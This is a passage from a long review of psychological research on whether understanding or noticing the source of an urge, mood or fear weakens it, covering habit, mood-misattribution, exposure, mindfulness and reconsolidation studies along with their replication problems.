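Moritz and colleagues tested self-help for hair pulling, skin picking, nail biting and similar behaviour. They randomly assigned 334 adults to a waiting list or to one of three groups that received the same three manuals in different orders. One manual taught habit reversal. The other two taught people to begin the usual movement, or just imagine beginning it, and then swerve away. After six weeks, the three groups had improved by about half a standard deviation more than the waiting-list group.

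Since everyone in treatment received every manual, the trial can't show how much habit reversal contributed, let alone awareness. The questionnaire had separate questions about how strong the urge was, how well people controlled it and how well they controlled the behaviour. The answers could show whether the urges had weakened, but the main analysis added them to the answers about distress and injuries.

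### Noting what sets off a snack

Some people try to learn the pattern behind a habit instead of catching each slip. In *Identifying the 'if' for 'if-then' plans*, Verhoeven, Adriaanse and colleagues (2014) studied 161 students who wanted to eat fewer unhealthy snacks. For a week, one group wrote down after each snack where they were, what they were doing, who was with them and their main reason for eating. The other group only rated, each day, how much they had snacked. The following week, the first group ate unhealthy snacks 1.49 times a day and the second group 1.84 times. Some students in each group had also made a plan for dealing with their main trigger, but the plan made no detectable difference.

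*Unhealthy snacking behavior and habit strength*, which also reports this experiment, includes results that count against the idea that the students snacked less because they now understood their triggers. Students who said that their triggers had become clear to them snacked about as often as those who didn't, with a correlation of −0.01. The students' average rating of how habitual their snacking was did not fall either, going from 3.66 out of 7 at the start to 3.79 at the end, though these figures combine both groups and could hide a fall among the students who noted their triggers. Those students were also in their second week of writing up every snack, and may have recorded fewer because they were tired of doing it.

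Simply keeping a record of a habit may help weaken it. *Effects of a Smartphone-Based Approach-Avoidance Intervention on Chocolate Craving and Consumption* cites research in which people who recorded their snacks each evening ate fewer of them, even if they weren't especially keen to change.

A recent trial suggests that a habit's strength may also fall. Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2026), in *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, asked 313 people to rate every evening how automatic one of their snacking habits felt. Most of them planned to replace the snack, talk themselves out of it or keep it out of the house. A control group of 50 was told not to work on the habit and just answered the questions. Over 12 weeks, the average rating for the whole sample fell from 2.63 to 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 4. Ratings fell faster in the first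 week among people with a plan, but by the end they had not fallen significantly more than the control group's.

Edgren and colleagues suggest that answering the daily questions may itself have weakened the habit. If so, this is the section's best evidence that attention can weaken a habit. But every participant wanted to cut down, and some in the control group may have tried to anyway. The study had no group without the daily questions, and participants answered only about half of them. After weeks of being asked about a habit, they may also have assumed it was fading.

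Even if the habits did weaken, attention may have worked indirectly, by getting people to skip the snack often enough for the link between setting and action to fade. The time this takes seems to vary widely. In *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* (2024), Edgren, Baretta and Inauen followed 194 people trying to break a habit, and the habit's strength took from 1 to 65 days to level off.

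### Can attention switch a habit off?

In Quinn and colleagues' account, a person holds back a habit that still pushes her to act. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) argues from evidence in rats that a habit can turn back into a deliberate action, so that there is less to hold back.

Researchers usually test for habit by first training a rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then give it pellets without the lever, followed by an injection that makes it ill, until it no longer wants them. Finally, they let it press the lever again without giving it any food. If the rat presses less than before, it was pressing to get the pellets, but if it presses as much as ever, it was pressing out of habit.

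Bouton believes that habits form when a reward becomes so predictable that an animal stops attending to what it is doing. In his laboratory's experiments, rats formed a habit when pressing earned pellets every time a tone sounded. Rats that could earn pellets during only half of the tones still pressed to get the pellets rather than out of habit, although both groups had earned rewards during the same number of tones.

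Surprise could reverse the change. When rats with an established habit got an unexpected meal of a different pellet just before the test, they pressed less if they had learned to dislike the original food. Moving rats to an unfamiliar box had a similar effect, much as moving to a meeting room did for the popcorn eaters. Bouton tentatively explains these results by attention, but the experiments did not measure it.

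His account doesn't imply that the habit disappears. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever in one box, then practised in a second box until pressing became a habit. When tested, they pressed deliberately in the first box and out of habit in the second. Someone who breaks a habit on holiday might likewise resume it when she is back in her kitchen.

Deliberate control also helps only if a person no longer wants what the action brings. Bouton's rats pressed less because the pellets now disgusted them, while rats that still liked the pellets kept pressing. If our smoker notices the cigarette in her hand, she may still want it and choose to smoke it.

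It is uncertain how far this applies to people. Bouton describes one experiment in which extended practice gave people a habit, as measured by the test used on rats, and several later experiments that did not reproduce the result. The later researchers concluded that they had not created a habit, but Bouton suggests that they might have, and that something in the procedure then switched it off. Edgren and colleagues doubt that people's behaviour divides neatly into habits and deliberate actions, since someone may start chopping vegetables out of habit and carry on because she wants dinner.

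Other psychologists argue that habits always serve some goal, perhaps an unconscious one. If they are right, showing someone that her habit defeats its goal might be enough to change it, provided the goal could be identified. Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that this theory can't be disproved, because whenever a study rules out one goal, a defender can propose another. Bouton's explanation for the failed experiments has a similar weakness unless researchers can say in advance which features of a procedure would switch a habit off.

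## When does learning the source of a feeling remove its influence?

People can be wrong about what a mood means. A woman who feels low on a wet afternoon may decide that her life is going badly, then change her mind when she realizes the rain may have caused her mood. A famous experiment on this kind of mistake is probably the best evidence that learning the source of a feeling can cancel its influence.

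### The weather and the soundproof room

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the experiment in 1983, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. An interviewer telephoned 84 students at the University of Illinois, pretended to be calling from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Some calls came on the first two sunny days of spring and others several days into a spell of rain. Students reported being less satisfied on the rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked in passing about the weather.

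According to a textbook from Lumen Learning, the weather still affected the moods of the students who had been asked about it, but they no longer judged their lives more negatively because of a bad mood. So asking about the weather removed one effect of the mood but not the mood itself.

The same paper reports a laboratory experiment with 61 students, which *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) describes more fully. The students sat in a small, dark, soundproof room and thought they were there to memorise piano notes. Some heard that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, others heard that it had made them elated, and a control group heard nothing about its effects. During a 25-minute wait, each student described a happy or sad event from their life in detail and then answered questions about their life as a whole.

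Writing about a sad event lowered students' satisfaction with their lives, but it had little effect on those who thought the room was depressing. Sad students who thought the room was elating were the least satisfied of all, presumably because they felt bad in spite of it. Beliefs about the room made no difference to the satisfaction of students who had written about happy events, perhaps because people look for an explanation mainly when they feel bad.

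Schwarz and Clore explain both experiments the same way. When people judge something as complicated as their own life, they implicitly ask themselves how they feel about it and treat whatever they are feeling as the answer. They assume the feeling is relevant, without consciously deciding that it is, until something suggests it has another source.

The stories about the room worked even though they were false, so their effect came from what the students believed about the source of their mood. We would expect this if the mood's influence depended on a belief, as Hume thought some passions do.

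Cravings may be less open to this kind of correction. Schwarz and Clore point out that anger is about something, while a bad mood need not be, and that people are less likely to mistake an emotion for a response to something else when its object is clear. A craving for a cigarette usually has a clear object. Our smoker may be wrong about what causes her craving, but she is unlikely to mistake it for a feeling about her marriage.

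### Looking for the effect in larger samples

Later studies have cast doubt on whether the weather affects people's judgements of their lives much. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) compares the 1983 result with two large surveys. In an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, the effect of the weather on life satisfaction was practically zero. An American survey of a million people found no effect either, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

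Simonsohn also finds the original effect implausibly large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. The gap in life satisfaction between people who married and people who lost a spouse in the past year is only about 1.5 points. The effect also depends on weather changing mood, and Yarkoni (2015), in *The mysterious inefficacy of weather*, notes that studies have mostly failed to find that it does.

These surveys didn't measure mood or remind anyone of the weather, so they don't directly test Schwarz and Clore's explanation, which Simonsohn says could still be right. *Happy weather*, a blog post about the answers of 11,000 Australians, reports that sunshine slightly raised satisfaction with life overall but not with work, health or home. That is roughly what we would expect if people rely on their feelings when a question is too broad to answer any other way.

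Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the link between mood and life satisfaction more directly, in nine experiments that repeated or adapted earlier ones. Their samples of 118 to 401 people were considerably larger than the original ones. Most of the experiments showed no significant effect of mood on judgements of life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than the earlier ones. Similarly, in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers successfully put people into good and bad moods, but this had little or no effect on what they reported about their work, health and personality.

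*The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review, describes an experiment in which people in an unpleasant room rated their lives as worse but their housing as better, perhaps because their own rooms seemed nice by comparison.

Moods probably do affect some judgements, but their effect on judgements of life satisfaction seems to be small. This makes it hard to test whether knowing the source of a mood removes its influence, because there is little influence to remove. The evidence that it does comes mainly from small, old experiments, and in the two best-known ones, knowing the source removed the influence only for people in bad moods.

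### Treating insomnia with a false explanation

Psychologists had tried a similar idea as a treatment more than a decade before Schwarz and Clore published their experiments. In 1970, Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a placebo to take at bedtime. They told one group that the pill would make them alert, with symptoms such as a racing heart, and another group that it would relax them. Surprisingly, the first group reported falling asleep faster than usual, while the second group reported taking longer.

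*Improving the academic performance of college freshmen* (Wilson and Linville, 1982) gives the usual explanation. A person who can't sleep may conclude that something is wrong with her, and this worry keeps her awake. If she can blame a pill for her racing heart, she worries less and falls asleep sooner. People who thought they had taken a sedative might instead have concluded that their insomnia was really bad, since they were still awake.

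Other researchers could not reproduce the reverse placebo effect. Kellogg and Baron (1975), in *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect*, repeated the experiment with 42 insomniacs and what they considered a more accurate measure of sleep. People who took the "arousing" pill under the original conditions showed an ordinary placebo effect, meaning the pill did what they had been told it would. Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976), in *The power of suggestion*, tested 48 insomniacs. They expected the reverse effect when they described the pill as changing arousal and an ordinary placebo effect when they described it as changing how fast people fall asleep, but they found the ordinary effect both times.

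Treatments for fear based on the same idea also had problems. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Studies published in the 1970s*, lists a 1979 paper by Kenrick and colleagues on misattribution in frightening situations, with "Four Failures to Replicate" in its title.

One reason for the failures may be that the false explanation creates two beliefs. A woman who thinks her pill is a stimulant has an innocent explanation for her racing heart, but she also has a reason to expect a bad night. Either belief could affect her sleep, and Storms and Nisbett's theory doesn't predict which will have the stronger effect.

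Wilson and Linville told half of a group of 40 worried first-year students that low marks in the first year usually have temporary causes and that most students' marks improve. By the end of the second year, one of the 20 students told this (5%) had left college, compared with five of the other 20 (25%), and the informed group's marks had improved more. But the difference in dropouts was only four students. The message also reassured students about the future, which might have helped even if they had learned nothing about why their marks were low.

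### Knowing is half the battle

In many cases, people also know exactly what is influencing them and are influenced anyway. *Knowing is Half the Battle* (Santos and Gendler, 2014) uses the term "G.I. Joe fallacy" for the belief that knowledge should be enough, after the 1980s American cartoon that ended each episode with the title phrase. Santos and Gendler argue that for most real decisions, knowing is much less than half the battle. A price of $19.99 feels considerably lower than $20 even to someone who knows about the trick.

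The essay is a provocation and offers no new data. Its examples include a finding that judges grant parole more readily after eating, which later researchers have disputed, and "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, which they have largely failed to reproduce. Its general point has better support elsewhere.

Visual illusions show most clearly that knowledge can fully correct a judgement while leaving the perception unchanged. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look different because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Someone who has measured both lines can still see one as longer, just as Spinoza's astronomer still sees a nearby sun. But she won't say that it is longer, or cut a shelf to the wrong length because of how it looks.

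In anchoring, people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Wilson and colleagues (1996) warned people that this could happen to them and asked them to avoid it, but their estimates still moved towards the number. Anchoring is worse than the illusion in one way, because the person's considered answer is wrong too.

Disgust can also persist despite what people know. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues in the 1980s, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew it was fudge. They also watched sugar poured into two bottles and put a "sodium cyanide" label on one themselves, but were then less keen on sugar from that bottle. Gendler has proposed the word "alief" for this kind of automatic response, which can conflict with what the person believes.

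*You Do It to Yourself* (Mikhael, Watson and colleagues, 2022) found that even attention can work like this. In earlier experiments, people's eyes were drawn to a coloured shape although looking at it sometimes gave them an electric shock. They might not have realised that their own glances caused the shocks, and might have thought it sensible to watch the danger. The 2022 study addressed this possibility, and people still looked at the shape when doing so was entirely counterproductive.

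### Placebos that patients know are placebos

Placebos may relieve symptoms even when patients know they are taking them. In 2010, Kaptchuk and colleagues told 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome that any pills they received would contain no active ingredient. After three weeks, 59% of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who received no pills.

In a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 randomised trials of these "open-label" placebos, Fendel and colleagues found an average benefit of about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was 0.39 when patients reported their own symptoms but only 0.09 when researchers used objective measures. Patients in these trials know whether they are getting the pills, and those who get nothing may be disappointed, so some of the benefit could be a change in what people report.

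A trial by Lembo and colleagues (2021) is more useful here because it varied what patients knew. They gave 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome an openly labelled placebo, a placebo that the patients thought might be peppermint oil, or no pills. Over six weeks, symptom scores fell by about 91 points with the labelled placebo, 100 with the concealed one and 52 with no pills, and the difference between the two placebos was not significant. Knowing that the pill was inert apparently reduced the benefit only slightly, if at all.

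Beliefs may still play a part. Kaptchuk's patients also heard that placebos had helped people with their condition through a natural response of mind and body. This explanation supports a patient's belief that taking the pill will help her, even when an honest label has removed the belief that it contains a drug, which placebos were supposed to need.

### What correction requires

Wilson and Brekke (1994) reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about a possible bias. In a passage that *Overcoming Bias* quotes, they describe the results as "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects", since awareness sometimes removed the bias and sometimes did not. To explain this, they proposed that a person can correct an unwanted influence only if she:

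- is aware of it
- wants to correct it
- knows its direction and roughly its size
- has enough control over her response to adjust it.

People meet the first condition more often than psychologists used to think. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues put 727 people through tasks that produce 11 well-known biases, then asked them whether and how each one had influenced them. Their answers correlated moderately with the real influence (between 0.3 and 0.45). This accuracy is far from perfect, but it's high enough that unawareness can't be the whole reason biases persist.

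The third condition is harder to meet. Someone who guesses the length of a river just after seeing a high number may know that her guess is probably too high, but not by how much. She can also correct too far. In an experiment by Strack and colleagues (1993), people saw either favourable or unfavourable words and then judged a stranger. Their judgements leaned towards the words, but when the researchers reminded them of the words, their judgements leaned the other way.

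The students in the rain had an easier task because they could ignore their mood and think about their lives, without working out how many points the mood had taken off their ratings. Something similar can help with anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price, and the price affected them less if they first had to think of reasons why it might be wrong. Those reasons gave them new evidence to work from, which a warning alone doesn't provide.

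A person can decide what to say about the lines in a visual illusion, or whether to eat fudge that disgusts her, but she can't control how the lines look to her or how the fudge makes her feel.

Kristal and Santos (2021) divide the cases covered by the G.I. Joe fallacy in a similar way. They call some biases encapsulated, meaning that a person's knowledge can't affect the process that produces them, however hard she concentrates. Other biases are attentional, and knowing about them can correct them if that knowledge comes to mind at the right moment. The weather effect would be attentional, because the students on the phone already knew it was raining and only needed someone to mention it while they were thinking about their lives.

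The distinction is helpful, but the same bias may belong to different groups in different people. *Sadness as information* (Mancini, 2026) cites experiments by Gasper and Clore (1998) in which bad moods made people think misfortunes were more likely. Pointing out another source for the feeling reduced its influence on people who were not generally anxious, but anxious people kept relying on it. Perhaps people who are often afraid come to trust their fear as a guide to danger, so one alternative explanation doesn't discredit it. If so, the more persistent a feeling is, the less it would help to know its source.

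### Does the influence have to run through a belief?

These cases give some support to the idea that learning the source of a feeling removes its influence when that influence depends on a belief. The gloomy students treated their mood as evidence about their lives, and stopped when they saw that it was evidence about something else. The Müller-Lyer illusion and the reaction to the fudge don't come from a belief, and information doesn't change them.

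Anchoring requires a more careful version of the idea. An irrelevant number can lead people to a belief, for example that a river is 3,000 miles long, without their believing that the number is informative. The number probably brings certain facts to mind, and people reason from those, so telling them that it is irrelevant doesn't contradict anything they thought. It therefore matters whether a belief sustains the influence, not just whether the influence produces one.

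Learning the source of a feeling doesn't always remove its influence. In the affect misattribution procedure, a pleasant or unpleasant picture flashes up just before an unfamiliar Chinese character, and people say whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. They tend to like characters that follow pleasant pictures. When Payne and colleagues (2005) explained in detail how the pictures worked and told people to resist their influence, the effect was just as strong. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* reports three experiments in which small changes to the answer options cancelled or even reversed the effect, which suggests that people use the feeling as information to answer the question. If so, Payne's warning should have helped, as the remark about the weather did.

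The most likely reason is that the feelings about the picture and the character arise almost together, so people can't tell them apart. Knowing the source of a feeling may therefore not be enough to remove its influence, even when that influence depends on taking the feeling as evidence. The person also has to be able to set the feeling aside and find something else to judge by.

If our smoker has been irritable all morning, she may decide that she hates her job. Learning that irritability is a symptom of nicotine withdrawal could change her mind about the job, but she would still be irritable and want a cigarette.

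## What does weaken a drive, and what part does understanding play?

Psychologists can weaken many fears, and their best-tested method involves very little explanation. A person repeatedly faces what she fears until it frightens her less. Related methods have had good results with compulsions and mixed results with cravings.

### How a fear fades and comes back

Much of the theory comes from an experiment on rats. A researcher plays a tone and follows it with a mild electric shock. After a few repetitions, the rat freezes whenever it hears the tone. The researcher then keeps playing the tone without the shock, and the rat gradually stops freezing. This is called extinction, and most psychologists think it explains how exposure therapy works. A patient who is afraid of spiders might look at a spider in a jar, then touch the jar, and eventually let the spider walk across her hand.

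One might assume that the rat unlearns the link between the tone and the shock. An influential mathematical model by Rescorla and Wagner (1972) works this way. In a simplified version, V is how strongly the rat expects a shock when it hears the tone, from 0 to 1. After each tone, V changes by

α(λ − V)

where λ is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it didn't, and α is the speed of learning. The rat therefore learns most when it is most surprised. If V starts at 1 and α is 0.3, one tone without a shock lowers V to 0.7, a second lowers it to 0.49, and ten bring it below 0.03. By then the rat has lost nearly all of its expectation, and the tone shouldn't frighten it anywhere.

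But the fear often returns. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* describes three ways this happens. The rat may freeze again after time has passed, when it hears the tone in a different place, or after a reminder, such as a mild shock.

Researchers call the return of fear after a change of place "renewal". *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes how they test for it, using boxes with different floors, walls and smells. Some rats learn to fear a tone in box A, go through extinction in box B, where they hear the tone without a shock until they stop freezing, and then return to box A. Others stay in the same box throughout. Fear comes back in the rats that return to box A, so some of the original learning must have survived extinction.

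Most researchers conclude that extinction creates a second memory, in which the tone is followed by nothing, and that this memory inhibits the first one without erasing it. According to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, the tone then has more than one meaning, and the animal's surroundings help determine which one applies. In unfamiliar places, too, the animal tends to respond to the old meaning, which suggests that the second memory is more closely tied than the first to the place where it formed.

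The same thing can happen to patients. Someone who has got used to spiders in a clinic may still panic when she finds one in her cellar. But *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect* reports that only 45 to 65% of people typically show renewal in experiments that don't involve fear.

Extinction does reduce a drive's motivational force, at least for a while and in a particular place. The tone frightens the rat less. Unlike Quinn's students, who held back a habitual word, the rat isn't holding back an urge to freeze. But its tendency to fear the tone remains, so a therapist who tests a fear only in her own office may overestimate how much it has weakened.

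Researchers can also tell people, unlike rats, that the shocks are over. When Hugdahl and Öhman did this in 1977, people stopped sweating at pictures of circles and triangles that had been paired with shocks, but kept sweating at pictures of snakes and spiders that had been paired with them too. Later experiments haven't always found this difference. If it is real, some learned fears depend on expecting a shock, and others continue even when people no longer expect one.

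### People who already know better

Many people with phobias know that their fear is excessive. Until 2013, the main American diagnostic manual required adults to recognise this before a doctor could diagnose a specific phobia. The adults who met that definition therefore show that knowing a fear is excessive isn't enough to end it.

A few hours of practice can achieve much more. In 1989, the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported on 20 patients with specific phobias, each treated in a single session that lasted about two hours on average. About four years after treatment, 90% were much better or had recovered. He had no comparison group, but long-standing phobias rarely disappear within hours on their own.

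Practice probably helps because avoidance keeps a phobia going. A woman who believes that house spiders are harmless may still leave the room every time she sees one, and so never find out what happens if she stays. As Koistinen's distinction would suggest, exposure works on what sustains the fear now, and the therapist doesn't need to know what started it.

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) provides a better test, because researchers have measured what patients know. A person with OCD has unwanted thoughts that frighten her, such as the thought that her hands carry a deadly infection, and performs compulsions such as washing to relieve the fear. In exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment, she might touch a door handle, for example, and then endure the fear without washing.

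Tjelle, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Concentrated ERP for Patients With Difficult‐to‐Treat OCD*, studied 163 Norwegians who had this treatment over four consecutive days. All had tried it before and had either not improved or relapsed. An interviewer rated each patient's insight on a single question, from 0 (excellent) to 4 (delusional). Insight here means seeing that the obsessions are irrational and the compulsions excessive. It does not include knowing why one developed OCD, or the understanding of relationships that psychodynamic therapists call insight.

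Before treatment, 58% of the patients had excellent insight and another 26% had good insight. They still averaged 27 out of 40 on the Yale-Brown symptom scale. Patients with better insight were no less ill at that point (the correlation with severity was only about 0.05). Few had poor insight, so the study provides little evidence about patients who are convinced their fears are realistic.

After four days, the average symptom score had fallen to 12.4, and a year later it was 14.4. Insight also improved, with the average rating falling from 0.59 to 0.33 (lower is better), but after a year it was back up to 0.53. The patients kept about 87% of their improvement in symptoms but less than a quarter of their gain in insight. If better insight had been holding their symptoms down, the symptoms would probably have returned as the insight faded.

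That argument has limits. A single question is a crude measure of insight, and more than half the patients already had the best possible rating, so theirs couldn't improve. Patients whose insight improved more during treatment also tended to have milder symptoms afterwards, including a year later. Tjelle and colleagues think that improving insight may be part of how the treatment works, but acknowledge that it could instead be a by-product of feeling better. Someone who has spent a day without washing and hasn't fallen ill, for example, has new evidence that her fear was unreasonable.

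The scores also don't show exactly what weakened, since some of the fall may reflect better control. Everyone had the exposure treatment, so the study can't show how they would have done without it, although people who have had OCD for an average of 16 years seldom improve this much in four days by chance.

### Watching an urge without explaining it

Exposure has been less successful with addiction. Conklin and Tiffany (2002) reviewed trials in which people with addictions repeatedly saw and handled cues such as cigarettes or bottles without using the drug, and found no consistent evidence that this helped. Renewal may be part of the reason, since our smoker could get used to a lighter in a laboratory and still want a cigarette at the bus stop.

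Mindfulness courses instead ask people to pay attention to the urge itself. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* describes one technique, urge surfing, in which a person imagines the urge as an ocean wave that rises, crests and subsides. She practices a form of momentary awareness, attending to her thoughts and bodily sensations while the urge lasts, without fighting it or acting on it.

In *Surfing the urge* (2009), Bowen and Marlatt exposed 123 student smokers to smoking cues and gave a randomly chosen group brief instructions of this kind. The two groups reported similar urges, but the students who received the instructions smoked fewer cigarettes over the next week. They may have become better at resisting an urge that was as strong as before. But the other students received no instructions, so any strategy might have helped as much. *Mindfulness, Acceptance and Defusion Strategies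 in Smokers* reviews an experiment with 61 smokers in which people who surfed their urges and people who tried to suppress them didn't differ in either craving or smoking a week later.

A longer programme, mindfulness-based relapse prevention, combines meditation with practice at recognising what triggers a relapse. Bowen, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Efficacy of Mindfulness-Based Relapse Prevention*, randomly assigned 286 people who had just completed treatment for drug or alcohol problems to one of three kinds of aftercare. One group took the mindfulness programme for eight weeks. Another took an equally long course in standard relapse prevention, which teaches people to identify risky situations and cope with them. The rest continued with the treatment agency's usual twelve-step groups.

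The groups didn't differ after three months. After six months, people from both courses were less likely than those in usual care to have used drugs or drunk heavily, and those on the standard course went longest before first using drugs. A year after the courses ended, the mindfulness group was doing better on some measures. In the previous 90 days, 8 of its 103 members had drunk heavily, compared with 17 of 88 from the standard course and 19 of 95 in usual care.

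These are small numbers, and about a fifth of the participants had dropped out of the assessments by then. Three of the researchers also earned money by training people in the mindfulness method. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the mindfulness course helped people recognise and tolerate craving. People on both courses recorded their cravings every day, but the paper doesn't report whether the cravings became weaker. In an earlier trial at the same agency, people who took a mindfulness course reported less craving over four months than people in usual care.

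The psychiatrist Judson Brewer has studied the link between craving and smoking more closely. In *Mindfulness training for smoking cessation*, Brewer, Mallik and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 88 smokers to eight sessions of mindfulness training or Freedom From Smoking, the American Lung Association's widely used course. Seventeen weeks after the sessions began, breath tests confirmed that 31% of the mindfulness group had not smoked for a week, compared with 6% of the other group.

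Elwafi and colleagues examined the 33 people who had received the mindfulness training, in a paper also titled *Mindfulness training for smoking cessation* (2013). Before the training, people with stronger cravings smoked more, with a correlation of 0.58. Afterwards, the correlation was only 0.13. They interpret this as craving having less influence on behaviour. However, they analysed no comparison group, and the correlation could have fallen simply because some people quit. People who have quit smoke no cigarettes however strong their cravings are, so the correlation tends to be weaker in a group with more quitters.

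The phone-app trial from the first section was larger and does have a suitable comparison group. *Craving to Quit* (Garrison, Pal and colleagues, 2018) reports its results for 143 smokers given mindfulness training and 182 who only monitored themselves. After six months, 9.8% of the mindfulness group and 12.1% of the other group had stopped smoking, a difference that could be due to chance. Cravings became weaker and less frequent in both groups, so the training probably wasn't the reason. The link between craving and smoking was weaker in the mindfulness group, but the statistical evidence for this was borderline. Even if the training did weaken the link, it didn't help more people quit.

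Later reviews are also less encouraging than Brewer's first trial. Cochrane's *Can mindfulness help people to stop smoking?* summarises Jackson and colleagues' review of 21 studies with 8,186 participants, which found no clear benefit. In the three studies that compared mindfulness training with an equally intensive course, people were about as likely to quit either way (ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.67 to 1.46). Cochrane's *Mindfulness-based interventions for substance use disorders*, which covers 40 trials on alcohol and other drugs, concludes that mindfulness may reduce days of use slightly compared with other treatments, and that its effect on craving is very uncertain. *Behavioral Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* cites a meta-analysis of nine trials in which mindfulness-based relapse prevention prevented relapse no better than comparable treatments.

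Some studies do find that craving falls. *Mindfulness-based treatment of addiction* describes a laboratory experiment in which smokers who paid mindful attention to smoking cues craved less and showed less activity in a brain region associated with craving. In *Mindfulness Training vs Recovery Support for Opioid Use, Craving, and Anxiety*, a trial with people taking buprenorphine for opioid addiction, craving fell more with mindfulness than with a support group, but illicit drug use did not. Bowen and Marlatt found the reverse. People in both groups of the buprenorphine trial seldom used opioids, so it could easily have missed an effect on use.

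*Added value of mindfulness in a digital cannabis intervention* describes a recent trial of online self-help for frequent cannabis users. People who received mindfulness exercises along with cognitive-behavioural therapy reduced their use for longer than people who received only the therapy. However, so many participants dropped out that the six-month result depends on assumptions about how they would have answered.

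So watching an urge may weaken it or make it easier to resist, but neither effect appears reliably. If urge surfing works mainly by improving control, a smoker who judges it by whether her cravings disappear may give up on a technique that was helping her.

### Putting fear into words

In affect labelling, a person not only notices what she is feeling but also says it. Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske tested it during exposure in *Feelings Into Words* (2012). They asked 88 people who were afraid of spiders to approach a live tarantula repeatedly. One group described their fear aloud, for example by saying that they were anxious the disgusting spider would jump on them. A second group tried to think about the spider in a less threatening way, a third talked about something unrelated, and a fourth said nothing.

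A week later, the researchers tested everyone with a spider in a different setting. Those who had named their fear sweated less than the other three groups. They also came slightly closer to the spider than those who had distracted themselves, although the difference in distance was not quite significant. They didn't report feeling any less afraid.

Surprisingly, saying "I'm scared" reduced the bodily response more than reinterpreting the spider did, even though reinterpretation comes closest to correcting a belief about it. Among people who named their feelings, those who used more fear words improved more. But the groups rated their own fear similarly, so whether the drive weakened depends on which measure one trusts. Niles and colleagues (2015) similarly found that, in people afraid of public speaking, labelling reduced bodily arousal more than exposure alone did, but didn't reduce reported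 anxiety any more than exposure alone.

Labelling may make people attend to the spider and their reaction at the same time, which could help them learn that the fear passes without harm. Nobody in the experiment had to know why spiders frightened them.

### Trying to change the memory itself

If extinction leaves the old memory intact, the effects of a treatment that altered the memory might last longer. Some researchers think such a treatment is possible because recalling a memory can briefly make it unstable, and the brain then has to store it again. They call this process reconsolidation. According to *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, a short reminder can start reconsolidation, whereas long or repeated exposure produces extinction.

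The proposed treatment combines the two. The person gets one short reminder, waits about ten minutes, and then goes through ordinary extinction while the memory is still unstable. The new information should then change the old memory instead of competing with it. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* explains how to check whether this happened. Researchers try to bring the fear back, for instance by changing the setting, and if the fear returns, the old memory was still there.

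*Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (Schiller et al., 2010) reported that a well-timed reminder stopped a learned fear from returning. People learned to fear a coloured square that sometimes came with a shock. The next day, they underwent extinction, seeing the square repeatedly without shocks. One group had been shown the square once ten minutes earlier, another six hours earlier, and a third had no reminder. A day later, fear, judged by how much people sweated, had returned in every group except the ten-minute one.

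Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing this. Kredlow and colleagues (2016) pooled the human studies and found that a reminder reduced the return of fear by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but results varied widely. In 2020, Chalkia and colleagues repeated Schiller's experiment using a preregistered plan, and the reminder made no lasting difference. They also reanalysed the original data and found that the result depended on which participants Schiller's team had left out. The method may work under conditions nobody has identified, but it isn't a dependable way to remove a fear.

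There is some evidence that it helps smokers. Germeroth and colleagues (2017) showed smokers either a short video of people smoking or a neutral one, followed by a long session of smoking cues. A month later, those who had seen the smoking video reported less craving in response to cues and smoked roughly seven cigarettes a day, compared with ten in the other group, but they were no less likely to relapse. The result needs repeating, especially given what happened in the fear studies.

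A related method uses the drug propranolol. Kindt and colleagues (2009) gave people the drug before reminding them of a picture that had come with a shock. The next day the picture no longer made them startle more, though they still expected the shock. Some later attempts to repeat this, including one by Kindt's own group, have failed. If the original result is right, people can lose a fear while still believing there is danger, just as people with phobias can fear things they don't believe are dangerous.

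In the reconsolidation experiments, the reminder is a coloured square or a video, which doesn't tell people why they are afraid or why they smoke. If the method works, it works because of the reminder's timing, so these experiments don't support Breuer and Freud's early idea that a symptom disappears when the patient recalls its origin.

### What understanding adds to treatment

Almost all of these treatments include some explanation. The patients in Norway began with a standard set of slides about OCD, and the first session of Brewer's course explained how smoking becomes a habit triggered by cues. Understanding can help such treatments in several ways, even if it doesn't weaken the drive by itself.

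Understanding a fear can help patient and therapist choose what to work on. Two people who refuse to fly may seem to have the same phobia, but one expects the plane to crash and the other expects to panic with no way out. The second might learn more from sitting in a crowded lift than from reading about aircraft safety. To plan the exposure, the therapist needs to know what each person fears now. How the fear began may offer clues, but it can also mislead, because the fear may have changed or spread since. Insight in psychodynamic therapy might help in the same way, if it shows a patient which relationships to handle differently.

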